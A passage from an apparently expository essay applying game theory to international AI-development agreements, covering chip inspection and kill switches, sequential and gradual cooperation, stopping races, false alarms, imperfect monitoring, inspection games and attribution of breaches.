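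Tampering with chips by hand is slow, whereas a software flaw could free many quickly. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing a random sample of perhaps one finished chip in 1,000. If someone had altered 1,000 chips in the factory, this would give a 63 percent chance of testing at least one of them, but only a 10 percent chance if they had altered 100. The tests might also miss a design flaw that every chip shared.

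Inspection loses its advantage if even a short breach could be decisive. In 2025, Aarne and Petrie thought a defector would have to finish within hours, which they did not find particularly plausible. But on Davidson's figures for 2040, a year of progress could take about 14 hours. A long build-up of computing power therefore weakens the case for relying on inspection alone.

### Whether kill switches reward striking first

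A kill switch creates a reason to strike first if the attacker can stop its rival's chips and keep its own running. Suppose that outcome is worth 3.2 to the attacker, compliance is worth 2.5, and mutual destruction is worth 1.5. Attacking is then worthwhile if the attacker thinks it has at least a 59 percent chance of escaping retaliation. A side that expects its rival to attack may strike first for a much smaller advantage, so kill switches could recreate Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

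Plan A's codes offer some protection because American chips would need a steady supply of them from China. If the United States attacked the facilities that sent the codes, its own chips would stop. A switch that worked by sending a command to destroy would instead reward the side that disabled its rival's command system first. The foreign data centres offer weaker protection than the codes, because seizing them would require military forces that might depend on the computing power the first strike had destroyed.

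The codes would not protect a country whose rival had secretly freed its own chips from needing them, because that rival could withhold codes without fearing retaliation. Aarne and Petrie's design carries a similar risk, because a state that had found a way around the rules could refuse to sign any update and let everyone else's chips lock.

Letting approvers extend the old rules helps, but the number of signatures required creates a further difficulty:

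- If one signature is enough, a state can agree to stricter rules and then secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres.
- If a majority is needed and there are three approvers, two of them can shut out the third.

One possible remedy is to keep each approver's signing key in a secure device that numbers every signature, so that no approver could secretly authorise two conflicting sets of rules. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

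Some governments might accept mutual destruction if it hurt their rival more. 1a3orn suggests that China could gain from mutual destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips. But the protected reserves in Plan A would give the United States an advantage in computing power. Larger Chinese reserves could preserve the balance from just before the breakdown, but the United States would have to give up the lead that the current reserves protect.

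## Whether it matters that rivals move at once or in turn

In most of the examples so far, each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. If one side moves first and the other sees the move, some agreements become much safer, while others remain as fragile as before.

### The same payoffs with moves in turn

We can solve such a game by working backwards from the last decision. In the stag hunt with C = 2.5, T = 2.0, R = 1.0 and S = 0.6, suppose A moves first and B sees what A did. If A kept the agreement, B gets 2.5 by keeping it too and 2.0 by breaking it, so B keeps it. If A broke it, B gets 0.6 by keeping it and 1.0 by breaking it, so B breaks it. A therefore expects 2.5 from keeping the agreement and 1.0 from breaking it, so A keeps it.

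In a stag hunt, taking turns removes the equilibrium in which both sides defect out of fear. B sees A's move before choosing, and A knows that B will match it, so A can cooperate safely.

If T rises to 3.2, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and taking turns doesn't help. If A cooperated, B would break the agreement to get 3.2 instead of 2.5, leaving A with 0.6. A does better to break the agreement at the start and get 1.0. In chicken, taking turns rewards whoever goes first, because the other side will back down.

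| Game | Equilibria when both choose at once | Result when A moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | Both keep the agreement, or both break it | Both keep it and get 2.5 each |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both break it | Both break it and get 1.0 each |
| Chicken | One side breaks it and the other keeps it | A breaks it and gets 3.2, and B gets 1.4 |

Both sides can keep an agreement in a prisoner's dilemma if a further move lets A respond to a breach by B before B gains from the breakout. A's threat to restart its own programme is believable because R exceeds S, so a breach would bring B 1.0 instead of 3.2. B therefore keeps the agreement, and A, knowing this, keeps it too. Gan's inspectors make this move possible, but only when they find the breach in time.

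The result assumes that play ends there and that A can use its last move only to answer a breach. If A could also use that move to break an agreement that B had kept, A would get 3.2 and B could not respond. Foreseeing this, B would expect 0.6 from keeping the agreement and 1.0 from breaking it, so it would break it. If B had another move after A's and could use it to start a breach, the roles would reverse. The outcome therefore depends on which side has the last move that the other cannot answer.

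### Experiments with moves in turn

If B cares only about its own payoff, A should never cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. People who play for money are less predictable. In *The Variability of Conditional Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas*, Gächter, Lee and Sefton (2022) asked 106 people online how they would play eight versions of the game. Each person chose a move as A and, as B, a response to each of A's possible moves. On average, 38 percent of the strategies for B matched A's move, 45 percent always defected, 12 percent always cooperated and 5 percent did the opposite of A's move.

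About half of these strategies therefore answered cooperation with cooperation. With Gan's payoffs, a much lower rate would be enough to make cooperating worthwhile for A. If p is the chance that B will reciprocate, cooperating is worth 2.5p + 0.6(1 − p) to A, which is more than 1.0 once p is above 21 percent.

But whether players reciprocated depended on the payoffs. Only 13 percent matched A's move in all eight versions, and another 13 percent always defected. The rest changed their strategy between versions. When mutual defection paid 400 tokens and mutual cooperation 500, raising the breakout payoff from 600 to 800 reduced the share of matching strategies from 44 to 27 percent in one comparison and from 48 to 35 percent in another. When mutual defection paid only 200, the same increase made little difference. The 800-token breakout payoff was only 60 percent above the cooperation payoff,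 whereas permanent control of a decisive technology could be worth many times as much as sharing it.

Clark and Sefton (2001) found in *The Sequential Prisoner's Dilemma* that the choice made by A, who moved first, was the most important influence on whether B cooperated. This suggests that B was reciprocating rather than being generous to everyone. Players faced a new partner in each of ten rounds, and cooperation declined with repetition. Doubling B's payoff for defecting after A cooperated made B significantly less likely to reciprocate.

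Taking turns can help much more when the same two players meet repeatedly. In theory, though, the minimum weight they must place on the future, δ, is the same whether they choose at once or in turn, so with Gan's payoffs it is still 0.32. This is because B, who moves second, is as tempted to defect as when both choose at once. A is not tempted, since B would see a breach and match it in the same round.

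The order of moves changes how much each side has to trust the other. When both choose at once, a side just above the threshold has to be almost certain that its rival will cooperate. When A moves first, B can avoid the exposed payoff by cooperating only after A has. A then needs to believe only that B understands its own interest.

In *The Effect of Sequentiality on Cooperation in Repeated Games*, Ghidoni and Suetens (2022) tested this with 540 participants in Valencia. Each played 50 repeated games and changed partners after each game. T was 50, R was 25 and S was 12, while C and the chance of another round varied. The table compares first-round cooperation in the last 20 games, when players had gained experience.

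| Cooperation payoff (C) | Chance of another round | Confidence in the other side needed when both choose at once | Effect of taking turns on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 50% | Cooperation is not an equilibrium | Little |
| 32 | 75% | 81% | About 40 percentage points more |
| 40 | 50% | 72% | About 40 percentage points more |
| 48 | 50% | 38% | About 40 percentage points more |
| 40 | 75% | 27% | Little |
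| 48 | 75% | 16% | Little |

Taking turns therefore made the most difference when cooperation was possible but risky. It added little when the players already cooperated nearly all the time, or when B had too much to gain by defecting. B reciprocated cooperation between 44 and 95 percent of the time, depending on the version. In the version where theory ruled out cooperation, a few players did most of the reciprocating, so a state that knew only the average rate could badly misjudge its rival.

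There is also evidence that taking turns can reduce cooperation. In *Sequential versus simultaneous contributions to public goods*, Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues (2009) had pairs of players contribute to a shared benefit. In one version, the players contributed less in total when they took turns, as theory predicted. The first player in such a game can give little and leave the other to make up the shortfall. Similarly, in the game of chicken, the side that moves first can exploit the other's wish to avoid the worst outcome.

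### Splitting an agreement into small steps

Rivals can also create more chances to respond by dividing one large exchange into many small ones. Schelling gives the example of two people who each promise a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does the same. Once one has paid, the other is tempted not to pay. If each pays in a hundred instalments of 10,000 dollars instead, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and both can see how much they would lose by ending the exchange.

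With Gan's payoffs, full cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, and a side that breaches the agreement unanswered gains another 0.7. If the rivals divide the agreement into ten equal steps, cheating on one step gains only 0.07, and the cheater loses 0.15 for every later step that would have gone ahead. The victim also loses only a tenth as much, so each side has less reason to defect out of fear.

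The final step remains a problem because a side that cheats on it has no later steps to lose. If both sides expect this, they have no future cooperation to protect at the ninth step either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier step. Small steps limit the damage from cheating, but they do not remove the incentive to cheat if everyone knows which step is last.

*Gradualism and Irreversibility* (Lockwood and Thomas, 2002) models two players who choose a level of cooperation in each period and can never lower it. Disarmament is one of its examples, since complex weapons may be difficult to rebuild. A player can punish the other only by refusing to make new concessions. The players cannot go straight to full cooperation, because neither would then have any further concessions to withhold if the other failed to do its part.

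In one of the paper's examples, a player's payoff in each period is the other player's level of cooperation minus half the square of its own. Full cooperation is a level of 1. If δ is 0.8, the best path that both would follow starts at 0.40 and continues with 0.50, 0.56 and 0.59. It approaches 0.80 but never reaches it.

The limit comes from the delay between giving and receiving. At a cooperation level of 0.8, each small increase lowers a player's own payoff by 0.8 times its size per period, starting immediately. The player gains from the other's next increase, but that arrives one period later and so counts for only 0.8 of its value. Above that level, the loss is greater than the gain. More patient players can get closer to full cooperation, but when payoffs change smoothly they always stop short of it.

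A large step that cannot be divided causes a more serious failure. Lockwood and Thomas give an example in which each player receives a large bonus when the other completes its contribution. The players never complete the exchange, however patient they are, because either could withhold its final contribution and still collect the bonus if the other contributed. Very patient players get an average payoff of about 0.5, although completion would have given them 1.5 each. A transfer that gives the recipient lasting control of a technology might be such a step.

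In this model, it matters little whether players move at the same time or in turn. Lockwood and Thomas show that taking turns never allows a better outcome than moving at the same time, though with their simplest payoffs the difference disappears as players become more patient. Letting players reverse a little of their cooperation helps more, because they can then punish each other more severely. Rivals may therefore do better with concessions they can partly withdraw.

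Small steps can also build trust between strangers. Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2018), in *Building Rational Cooperation On Their Own*, let players decide how to divide the stakes between two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. They reasoned that some people will cooperate if they think their partner is likely enough to do so. A low-stakes first round lets such people identify each other with little to lose, but if the stakes rise too much in the second round, everyone will be tempted to defect.

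Schelling warned that a defector can use small steps as well. If a rival has threatened one drastic response, a series of minor breaches may never give it a clear occasion to act. He recommended dividing the threat too. A donor that threatens to end all foreign aid may not be believed, but it can reduce the aid slightly each time the recipient misuses some of it. When the forbidden act cannot be divided, the threat can apply to preparations for it. Under joint control, for example, a side could lose some privileges for refusing an inspection, long before anyone proved it was running a secret programme.

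He also saw a danger in settling all the minor disputes first. If East and West had only the final disposition of territory and armaments left to negotiate, they would have no smaller bargains to establish good faith.

### Sharing discoveries to keep a laggard from racing

A leader might prevent a race by giving some of its discoveries to the side that is behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the premise that laggards take more risks. In the experiment, paired participants represented competing companies and chose between safe and unsafe development over an average of ten rounds. Whoever had made the most progress at the end won technological supremacy.

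Gan's values for survival, control and costs show how sharing could work. If the leader advances and shares nothing, the laggard expects 0.6 from holding back and 1.0 from racing, so it races and both get 1.0. Suppose instead that the leader shares enough discoveries to give the laggard a quarter of the eventual control, which is worth 1. The payoffs if the laggard holds back are then:

- Laggard: 0.8 × (1 + 1) − 0.2 = 1.4
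- Leader: 0.8 × (1 + 3) − 0.8 = 2.4

The leader and the laggard both do better than in a race, and the leader does almost as well as it would under a mutual pause. The leader does not need to inspect the laggard, because the laggard gains by holding back even if it could race in secret.

This does not hold if the discoveries would let the laggard win more than two-thirds of the control in a race, because it would then accept them and race anyway. Sharing can also backfire when the laggard is far behind. A laggard that expects less than a third of the control from racing would hold back even if the leader shared nothing, and the leader's discoveries might make it a serious competitor.

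The laggard also has to believe that the sharing will continue. A leader that promised to share control after winning would have little reason to keep its promise, so the leader has to share discoveries as it makes them. The laggard can test what it receives and start racing if the supply stops. But it cannot easily tell whether the leader is hiding its best work, and the last discovery before a decisive breakthrough may be the one the leader most wants to withhold. Even when sharing removes the need to verify the laggard's restraint, the laggard cannot be sure that the leader is sharing everything.

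### When stopping is permanent

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement was very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from these remarks and ask how far two competing firms would go before stopping.

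In their model, both firms advance at the same speed until they stop, and neither can resume after stopping. Profits and the risk of disaster depend on the firms' progress much as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing. Here, however, the risk disappears once both firms have stopped, and they keep earning profits from what they have built.

If each firm immediately sees the other stop, neither advances past the level of technology at which going further would not be worthwhile even if its rival stood still. A firm that stops there can count on its rival to stop too, so it does not have to fear being left behind. The minimum is the level at which a firm with no competitor would stop. In one of the paper's examples, a monopolist stops after about 1.9 units of progress, while two competing firms can reach about 3.5.

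The result changes if some danger remains after the firms stop. They then have reason to stop only if further progress would increase the danger fast enough. Firms that already face a severe risk have less future profit to protect, so a higher level of risk can prolong the race.

If one firm stops first and its rival is slow to detect this, the rival keeps gaining ground and risking disaster. If detection is too slow, it becomes an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes, although stopping can remain one too. If detection is fast enough, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium, but each prefers that the other stop first. They therefore overshoot the limit, by an amount that shrinks towards zero as detection gets faster.

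Fudenberg and Koh illustrate this with a very dangerous race, in which disaster strikes after one year of racing on average. Advancing raises a firm's profit by 50 percent a year and reduces its rival's by 25 percent, and the firms discount future profits at 10 percent a year. Racing forever is an equilibrium only if the average detection delay is longer than about 15 years. In a less deadly race, detection would have to be faster to rule out racing forever.

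All of this assumes that each firm is certain that its rival is rational. Fudenberg and Koh then allow for the possibility that the rival will never stop, whatever happens. With the same numbers and an average delay of two years, there are three zones of trust:

- **Less than a 9 percent chance that the rival is rational.** Both firms race until disaster in every equilibrium.
- **Between 9 and 17 percent.** Two rational firms can stop together immediately, but racing until disaster is also an equilibrium. Neither would stop first if it expected the other to keep racing until it heard the news.
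- **More than 17 percent.** Stopping first is worthwhile even against a rival that will not stop until it hears the news. Endless racing becomes less likely as trust grows. At 50 percent, two rational firms race forever with a probability of at most 4 percent.

The danger from a rival that really will never stop remains in every zone.

### Why faster detection can make stopping harder

Two rational firms can stop together on an agreed date, or one can stop first and the other can follow once it hears the news. Faster detection makes the agreed date harder to keep, because the sooner a firm can confirm that its rival has stopped, the less it risks by continuing past the date until it has that confirmation. But faster detection also makes it safer to stop first, because a rational rival will follow sooner.

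The table shows both effects when each firm thinks there is about an 8 percent chance that the other is rational. The amounts are in years of current profit and apply if the rival turns out to be rational. At such low odds, an advantage must be worth at least 4.8 years of profit to make up for the likely case that the rival never stops.

| Average detection delay | Advantage of stopping on the agreed date over waiting for proof | Advantage of stopping first over racing forever | Result |
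|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 5.4 | 1.4 | Stopping together and racing forever are both equilibria |
| 1 year | 3.1 | 3.5 | Both race until disaster |
| 6 months | 1.9 | 5.1 | Stopping first is worthwhile |

With a delay of one year instead of three, the firms can therefore no longer stop together. Cutting the delay to six months makes stopping possible again, but one firm has to stop first. The improvement is small at this level of trust, because the probability that two rational firms race forever could still be as high as 90 percent. If each firm believed there was a one-in-three chance that the other was rational, the same six-month delay would lower that maximum to 3 percent.

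Better inspection could therefore weaken a pause that depended on both sides stopping on the same day, unless the improvement was large or the rivals also trusted each other more. This assumes that stopping is permanent and that each side wants proof before it stops. When firms can change speed at any time, Fudenberg and Koh find that shorter delays help sustain restraint. They also expect that if firms could resume after stopping, the threat of resuming could support an earlier stop, but could also prolong a race past the limit that holds when stopping is permanent.

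## What false alarms and missed cheating do to an agreement

Friedman and Oprea's players saw every defection as it happened, and Gan's inspectors never report cheating that did not occur. Real inspectors may miss cheating, raise a false alarm, or discover a breach without knowing who was responsible.

In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2019) give examples of all three from cyberwarfare. The Stuxnet worm disrupted centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetence or domestic sabotage. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported a suspected Russian attempt to break into its voter database, but the hackers were working for the party's Michigan branch, which wanted to simulate a Russian attack. In 1998 American investigators attributed intrusions into military networks to Iraq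 and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where it found only a room full of servers. The culprits were two sixteen-year-olds in San Francisco and an eighteen-year-old Israeli.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose two rivals play the repeated prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before and a δ of 0.9. They cannot see each other's moves, but at the end of each period both see whether an alarm has gone off. If both complied, the alarm goes off with probability f, the false-alarm rate, which is 5 percent. If one cheated, it goes off with probability d. After any alarm, both race forever.

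Let V be the average value per period of keeping the agreement. A side gets C now. From the next period on, it gets V if there was no alarm and R if there was:

V = (1 − δ)C + δ[(1 − f)V + fR].

Solving for V gives

V = R + (1 − δ)(C − R)/[1 − δ(1 − f)] = 1.0 + 0.15/0.145 = 2.03.

Without false alarms, the agreement would be worth 2.5, which is 1.5 more than a race. A 5 percent error rate removes almost a third of that gain, even though nobody ever cheats. The agreement lasts 20 periods on average.

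False alarms also make cheating harder to deter. Cheating for one period gains T − C. It also raises the chance of an alarm from f to d, and an alarm costs the cheater V − R in every later period. Complying is at least as good if

(1 − δ)(T − C) ≤ δ(d − f)(V − R).

The left side is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07. On the right, δ(V − R) is 0.9 × 1.034 = 0.931, so d − f must be at least 0.07/0.931, or 7.5 percentage points. Cheating must therefore set off the alarm at least 12.5 percent of the time. With no false alarms, 5.2 percent would be enough.

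| False alarms per period | Value of the agreement | Detection needed to deter cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 5.2% |
| 1% | 2.38 | 6.7% |
| 5% | 2.03 | 12.5% |
| 10% | 1.79 | 19.9% |
| 20% | 1.54 | 34.5% |

The required rate rises because the agreement is worth less, so a cheater has less to lose, and because the agreement might have collapsed even if the cheater had complied.

### Why punishment should end

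Permanent collapse is a harsh response to an alarm that may be false. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem in cartels. The firms in their model agree to restrict output to keep the price high, but each firm sees only the market price, not how much the others produce. The price falls when a firm overproduces, but also when demand is weak. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price drops below it, they all compete normally for a fixed number of periods and then restrict output again.

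No firm ever cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war punishes firms that kept the agreement. The firms know this but still respond to low prices with a price war, because otherwise each would have a reason to overproduce. Once the others are competing, no firm gains by restricting its output alone.

Repeated price wars may therefore be part of a working cartel, although observers often take them as proof that it has failed. Green and Porter suggest American rail freight in the 1880s as a likely case. In their example, which uses numbers close to Porter's estimates for that industry, the price falls below the trigger in 2.5 percent of normal weeks and each price war lasts ten weeks. The firms then have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in price wars.

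A temporary race would help the two rivals in the same way. The next table shows the shortest race that still deters cheating, with the false-alarm rate held at 5 percent.

| Chance that cheating sets off the alarm | Shortest race that deters | Value of the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | Permanent | 2.03 |
| 20% | 5 periods | 2.27 |
| 50% | 2 periods | 2.38 |
| 100% | 1 period | 2.44 |

Some loss remains however well the rivals choose the punishment. If they could adjust its length exactly, the agreement would be worth

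V = C − (T − C)/(d/f − 1).

Each side's loss depends on the temptation to cheat and on how much more often the alarm goes off when someone cheats. If cheating sets it off ten times as often as compliance does, each side loses 0.7/9, or about 0.08. If cheating sets it off only twice as often, each loses 0.7. More patience does not reduce this loss when the alarm gives only a yes or a no.

The firms in Green and Porter's model can start and end a price war together because they all see the same price. Governments that relied on secret intelligence would not have this advantage. One government might respond to an alarm by punishing the other, which had seen no alarm and would mistake the punishment for a first defection. A joint inspectorate that reported its findings to both sides would reduce this risk.

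### When a faster reaction does harm

A faster reaction leaves a cheater less time to profit, but it also leaves its rival less time to collect evidence. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) compares the effects of more patience, shorter periods between moves, and shorter delays in reporting information. All three have the same effect when players see everything. When monitoring is imperfect, more patience always makes more cooperation possible, but the other two changes always make less cooperation possible if the players are already patient.

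The type of signal also matters. Sannikov and Skrzypacz (2007), in *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*, explain that when players move often, they rarely receive more than one signal per period. If signals indicate cheating, the players can punish when one arrives, and limited cooperation is possible. If signals indicate good conduct, the players can punish only when no signal arrives, which happens in nearly every short period.

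Suppose that evidence of cheating, such as the apparent discovery of a hidden data centre, turns up an average of 0.05 times a month if both sides comply and 0.35 times if one side cheats. Evidence of good conduct, such as a clean inspection, turns up an average of three times a month if both comply and once a month if one side cheats.

| Suspicious event | Chance if both comply | Chance if one cheats | Ratio |
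|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence of cheating within a month | 4.9% | 29.5% | 6.0 |
| Evidence of cheating within a day | 0.17% | 1.16% | 7.0 |
| No evidence of good conduct for a month | 5.0% | 36.8% | 7.4 |
| No evidence of good conduct for a day | 90.5% | 96.7% | 1.07 |

By the formula above, rivals who reacted every month to missing evidence of good conduct would lose 0.11 each. If they reacted every day, they would lose about 10, far more than the agreement is worth, so they could not cooperate.

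Reacting daily to evidence of cheating can work. Waiting a month allows a better test, because two pieces of evidence in one month are 40 times as likely if someone is cheating as if no one is. But a test that requires two pieces would catch a cheater in only 5 percent of months, so it would deter only very patient rivals.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that cooperation becomes impossible when three conditions hold together:

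- Information arrives as a continuous noisy stream, without sudden events.
- The players can respond to it quickly.
- It depends only on the total of what they do, so it does not show who cheated.

The result contradicted many economists' intuition, because cooperation fails even when the average price clearly shows whether the firms are colluding. Each firm reacts to the latest small movement in the price, which is mostly noise, so the firms start far too many unjustified price wars. Cooperation works best when the time between moves is neither very short nor very long.

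Inspectors who react too soon give up evidence they could have gained by waiting. Suppose they read a site's electricity use every week, and cheating raises the reading by half a standard deviation of its normal random variation. A test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate catches cheating 13 percent of the time after one reading, 26 percent after four and 64 percent after sixteen. Testing every week would also produce an average of 2.6 false alarms a year, compared with about one every six years if inspectors tested every sixteen weeks.

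Members of the lysine cartel, which fixed the price of an animal feed additive, first agreed on a target price, but when the price fell they could not tell who was overproducing. They then had a trade association collect each company's sales every month, and any company that had sold too much had to buy from those that had sold too little. As Sannikov and Skrzypacz point out, the monthly figures slowed the flow of information and identified the culprit. Making the culprit pay the others also punishes cheating without a price war that hurts everyone.

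Some laboratory evidence supports the effect. In *Flexibility and Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo varied how long players had to wait before changing their output in a repeated market game with noisy prices. They found that being able to react quickly no longer helped players collude when monitoring was imperfect.

These findings are compatible with Friedman and Oprea's, because their players had perfect information and lost no accuracy by reacting in half a second. Reacting quickly helps when the evidence is conclusive. When it is ambiguous, more inspectors or better instruments can produce a reliable answer sooner, but promising to act on every reading makes matters worse.

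### Why an inspected party sometimes cheats

So far, the chance of an alarm has been fixed. But an inspector also has to decide how often to inspect, and the inspected party tries to predict that decision. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the study of such problems to arms control and disarmament in the 1960s. It treats inspection as a statistical test of compliance, except that the inspected party chooses its conduct strategically.

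Suppose side A can inspect side B, and that inspecting lowers A's payoff by 0.1 but always reveals cheating in time for A to respond. The payoffs are otherwise as before, so cheating leads to a race if A inspects and to a successful breakout if A does not.

If B always complied, A would stop paying for inspections. B would then cheat, A would start inspecting again, and B would go back to complying. The only equilibrium is one in which both choose at random:

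- A inspects with a probability of 32 percent, the same threshold as in Gan's model, which makes complying and cheating equally good for B.
- B cheats with probability 0.1/(R − S), or 25 percent, which makes inspecting and not inspecting equally good for A.

How often B cheats depends on A's payoffs. If inspections cost A half as much, B cheats half as often. If B faces a heavier penalty, A inspects less and B cheats as often as before.

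A can do better by announcing its strategy first and committing to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership. If A commits to inspecting slightly more than 32 percent of the time, B does best to comply, and A's average payoff rises from 2.03 to 2.47 while B's stays at 2.5. A announces only the probability of an inspection, so B still does not know when one will happen.

Once B complies, A is tempted to save money by skipping inspections, so A's commitment to inspect has to be binding. Gan's countries bind themselves by paying for monitoring before either decides whether to cheat. An agreement could also require a minimum number of random inspections.

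Much of the theory treats inspection as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss and the inspected party only wants to avoid or delay detection. Avenhaus and Canty (2009), in *Inspector Leadership*, ask whether that model is justified. A zero-sum model would miss the benefit of commitment in this example, where A gains and B loses nothing.

False alarms complicate an inspector's choice. *Inspector Leadership Games* (1992) shows that in a long agreement where both sides discount the future, two averages can be enough to judge a test: the time to an alarm when the other party complies and the time to an alarm when it cheats. In the example with permanent collapse, these are 20 and 8 periods at the minimum level of detection. Eight periods may still be too long. *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001) adds a critical time, much like the response window, within which inspectors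 must find a breach to meet the agreement's objectives.

### When the culprit is uncertain

Baliga and colleagues model a defender who faces several possible attackers. The defender benefits from retaliating against the right one but loses by retaliating against an innocent one. Each attacker is therefore safer from retaliation when the others are more likely to attack. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be responsible for an attack. If B becomes three times as likely to attack as A, the chance that A was responsible falls from 50 to 25 percent. The defender becomes less willing to retaliate against A, so A also attacks more often.

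Attackers can deliberately add to the confusion. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics.

Better intelligence usually helps the defender. Reducing false alarms always strengthens deterrence, and so does detecting more attacks whose source is clear. But Baliga and colleagues found that better intelligence can also weaken deterrence. If the defender starts to detect many attacks whose source is hard to identify, each alarm becomes weaker evidence against any one suspect.

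The other way is to seek too much certainty. Suppose the defender retaliates when it is at least 75 percent sure who attacked, and the evidence in a certain kind of case makes it 80 percent sure. Further investigation would make it 95 percent sure in some of these cases and only 60 percent sure in the rest. The defender would then no longer retaliate in the 60 percent cases, so more culprits would go unpunished, and attackers who foresaw this would attack more.

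Committing in advance to a policy of retaliation makes every attacker less likely to attack. But when attacks are rarer, a larger share of alarms are false, so the defender should not necessarily retaliate more after every alarm. Suppose the alarm goes off 50 percent of the time after cheating and 5 percent of the time otherwise. An alarm is then 53 percent likely to be genuine if a rival cheats in one period out of ten, but only 9 percent likely if it cheats in one period out of a hundred.

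Gaining a milder way to retaliate can also weaken deterrence, because the defender may use it instead of a more severe one. In this model, the defender always benefits from gaining a weapon more destructive than any it already had. The first result complicates Schelling's advice to divide a threat into small steps, which are easier to carry out on weak evidence but may give a rival less reason to comply.

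When a breach appears in an agreement between two rivals, there is usually only one obvious suspect. But a company might have broken the rules without its government's knowledge, or a third state might have faked the breach to bring the agreement down.

### Leniency in the laboratory

Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people cope with such errors. They had 384 participants at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a 7/8 chance of another round. The computer reversed each move with a probability of 0, 1/16 or 1/8, which the players knew. It told the player whose move it had reversed, but the partner saw only the resulting move and could not tell an accidental defection from a deliberate one.

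The rewards for cooperation also varied. At an error rate of 1/8, players cooperated 32 percent of the time in versions where cooperation could not be an equilibrium and 49 to 61 percent in versions where it could. The table shows the effect of errors in the version with the greatest benefit from cooperation, where C was 6, T was 8, R was 0 and S was −2.

| Error rate | Cooperation in all rounds | Cooperated after the partner's first defection | Returned to cooperation after punishing |
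|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1 in 16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
| 1 in 8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A small risk of error did not reduce cooperation, because players adapted to it. They became slower to punish a first defection (more lenient) and more willing to cooperate again after punishing (more forgiving). Many wrote afterwards that they had assumed the first defection was a mistake. Strategies such as tit for tat, which copies the partner's last move, do badly when errors are possible because one error can lead two players to take turns punishing each other.

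*Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* reports an experiment in which the most successful strategies were lenient, and many were also forgiving, in the versions where cooperation could be an equilibrium. In the other versions, always defecting earned the most. FORRT's entry on the paper in a public atlas of replications lists one later attempt to repeat the experiment, which succeeded.

But a rival can exploit leniency. One common strategy in the experiment was to defect only after the partner had defected twice in a row. A partner who knew this could safely defect every second round, so the strategy was never an equilibrium. A lenient but unforgiving strategy, which tolerated one bad round but defected forever after two in a row, was an equilibrium in the version shown in the table when the error rate was 1/8.

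### When one missed breach is decisive

Thirty points in the experiment were worth a dollar, so a player who overlooked a defection lost a few cents and carried on. The worked example has also assumed that the agreement continues after a missed breach. Suppose instead that a cheater who sets off no alarm in the first period keeps the breakout payoff forever. Cheating is then worth T − δd(T − R), and complying is still worth V, so deterrence requires

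d ≥ (T − V)/[δ(T − R)] = 1.17/1.98 = 59 percent.

The requirement was 12.5 percent when the agreement could survive a missed breach. Even without false alarms, it would now be 35 percent.

If one period is enough for a decisive breakout, the injured side cannot safely ignore the first alarm. If a breakout takes longer, it may be able to wait for a second alarm. The table rests on three assumptions: cheating sets off the alarm 50 percent of the time in each period, false alarms occur 5 percent of the time, and a response in the last period is still in time.

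| Periods needed for a decisive breakout | Respond after | Chance of stopping a breakout | Chance of responding to an innocent rival in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The first alarm | 75% | 10% |
| 2 | The second alarm | 25% | 0.3% |
| 4 | The first alarm | 94% | 19% |
| 4 | The second alarm | 69% | 1.4% |

Under Gan's threshold, monitoring must have at least a 32 percent chance of stopping a breakout. If the rivals wait for a second alarm before responding, monitoring still meets that threshold when a breakout takes four periods, but not when it takes two. Anything that slows a breakout therefore also lets the rivals be more lenient.

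A temporary race is risky for the same reason. Green and Porter's firms can return to their agreement after ten weeks of low prices, but one side might win a race for a decisive technology before the punishment was due to end. A demand for an immediate inspection would be a safer first response, because it does little harm if the alarm was false and may settle the question before the response window closes. But the accused side may refuse the inspection to protect military secrets, and its rival would then have to decide whether the refusal was evidence of cheating.

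## When the first defection comes

Rivals may keep an agreement for years and then break it at a moment both could have predicted. The timing can depend on a known end to the agreement, the advantage of defecting just before the other side does, or a steady decline in the time available to respond to a breach.

### Reasoning back from a known end

Suppose two rivals play the prisoner's dilemma with Gan's payoffs for exactly ten rounds, and both know there will be ten. In the tenth round, as in the last of Schelling's instalments, they have no future cooperation to protect, so both defect. That removes the reason to cooperate in the ninth round, and so on back to the first. Both therefore defect throughout and get 10 in total, instead of the 25 they would get by cooperating throughout. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction, and it applies equally to a thousand rounds.

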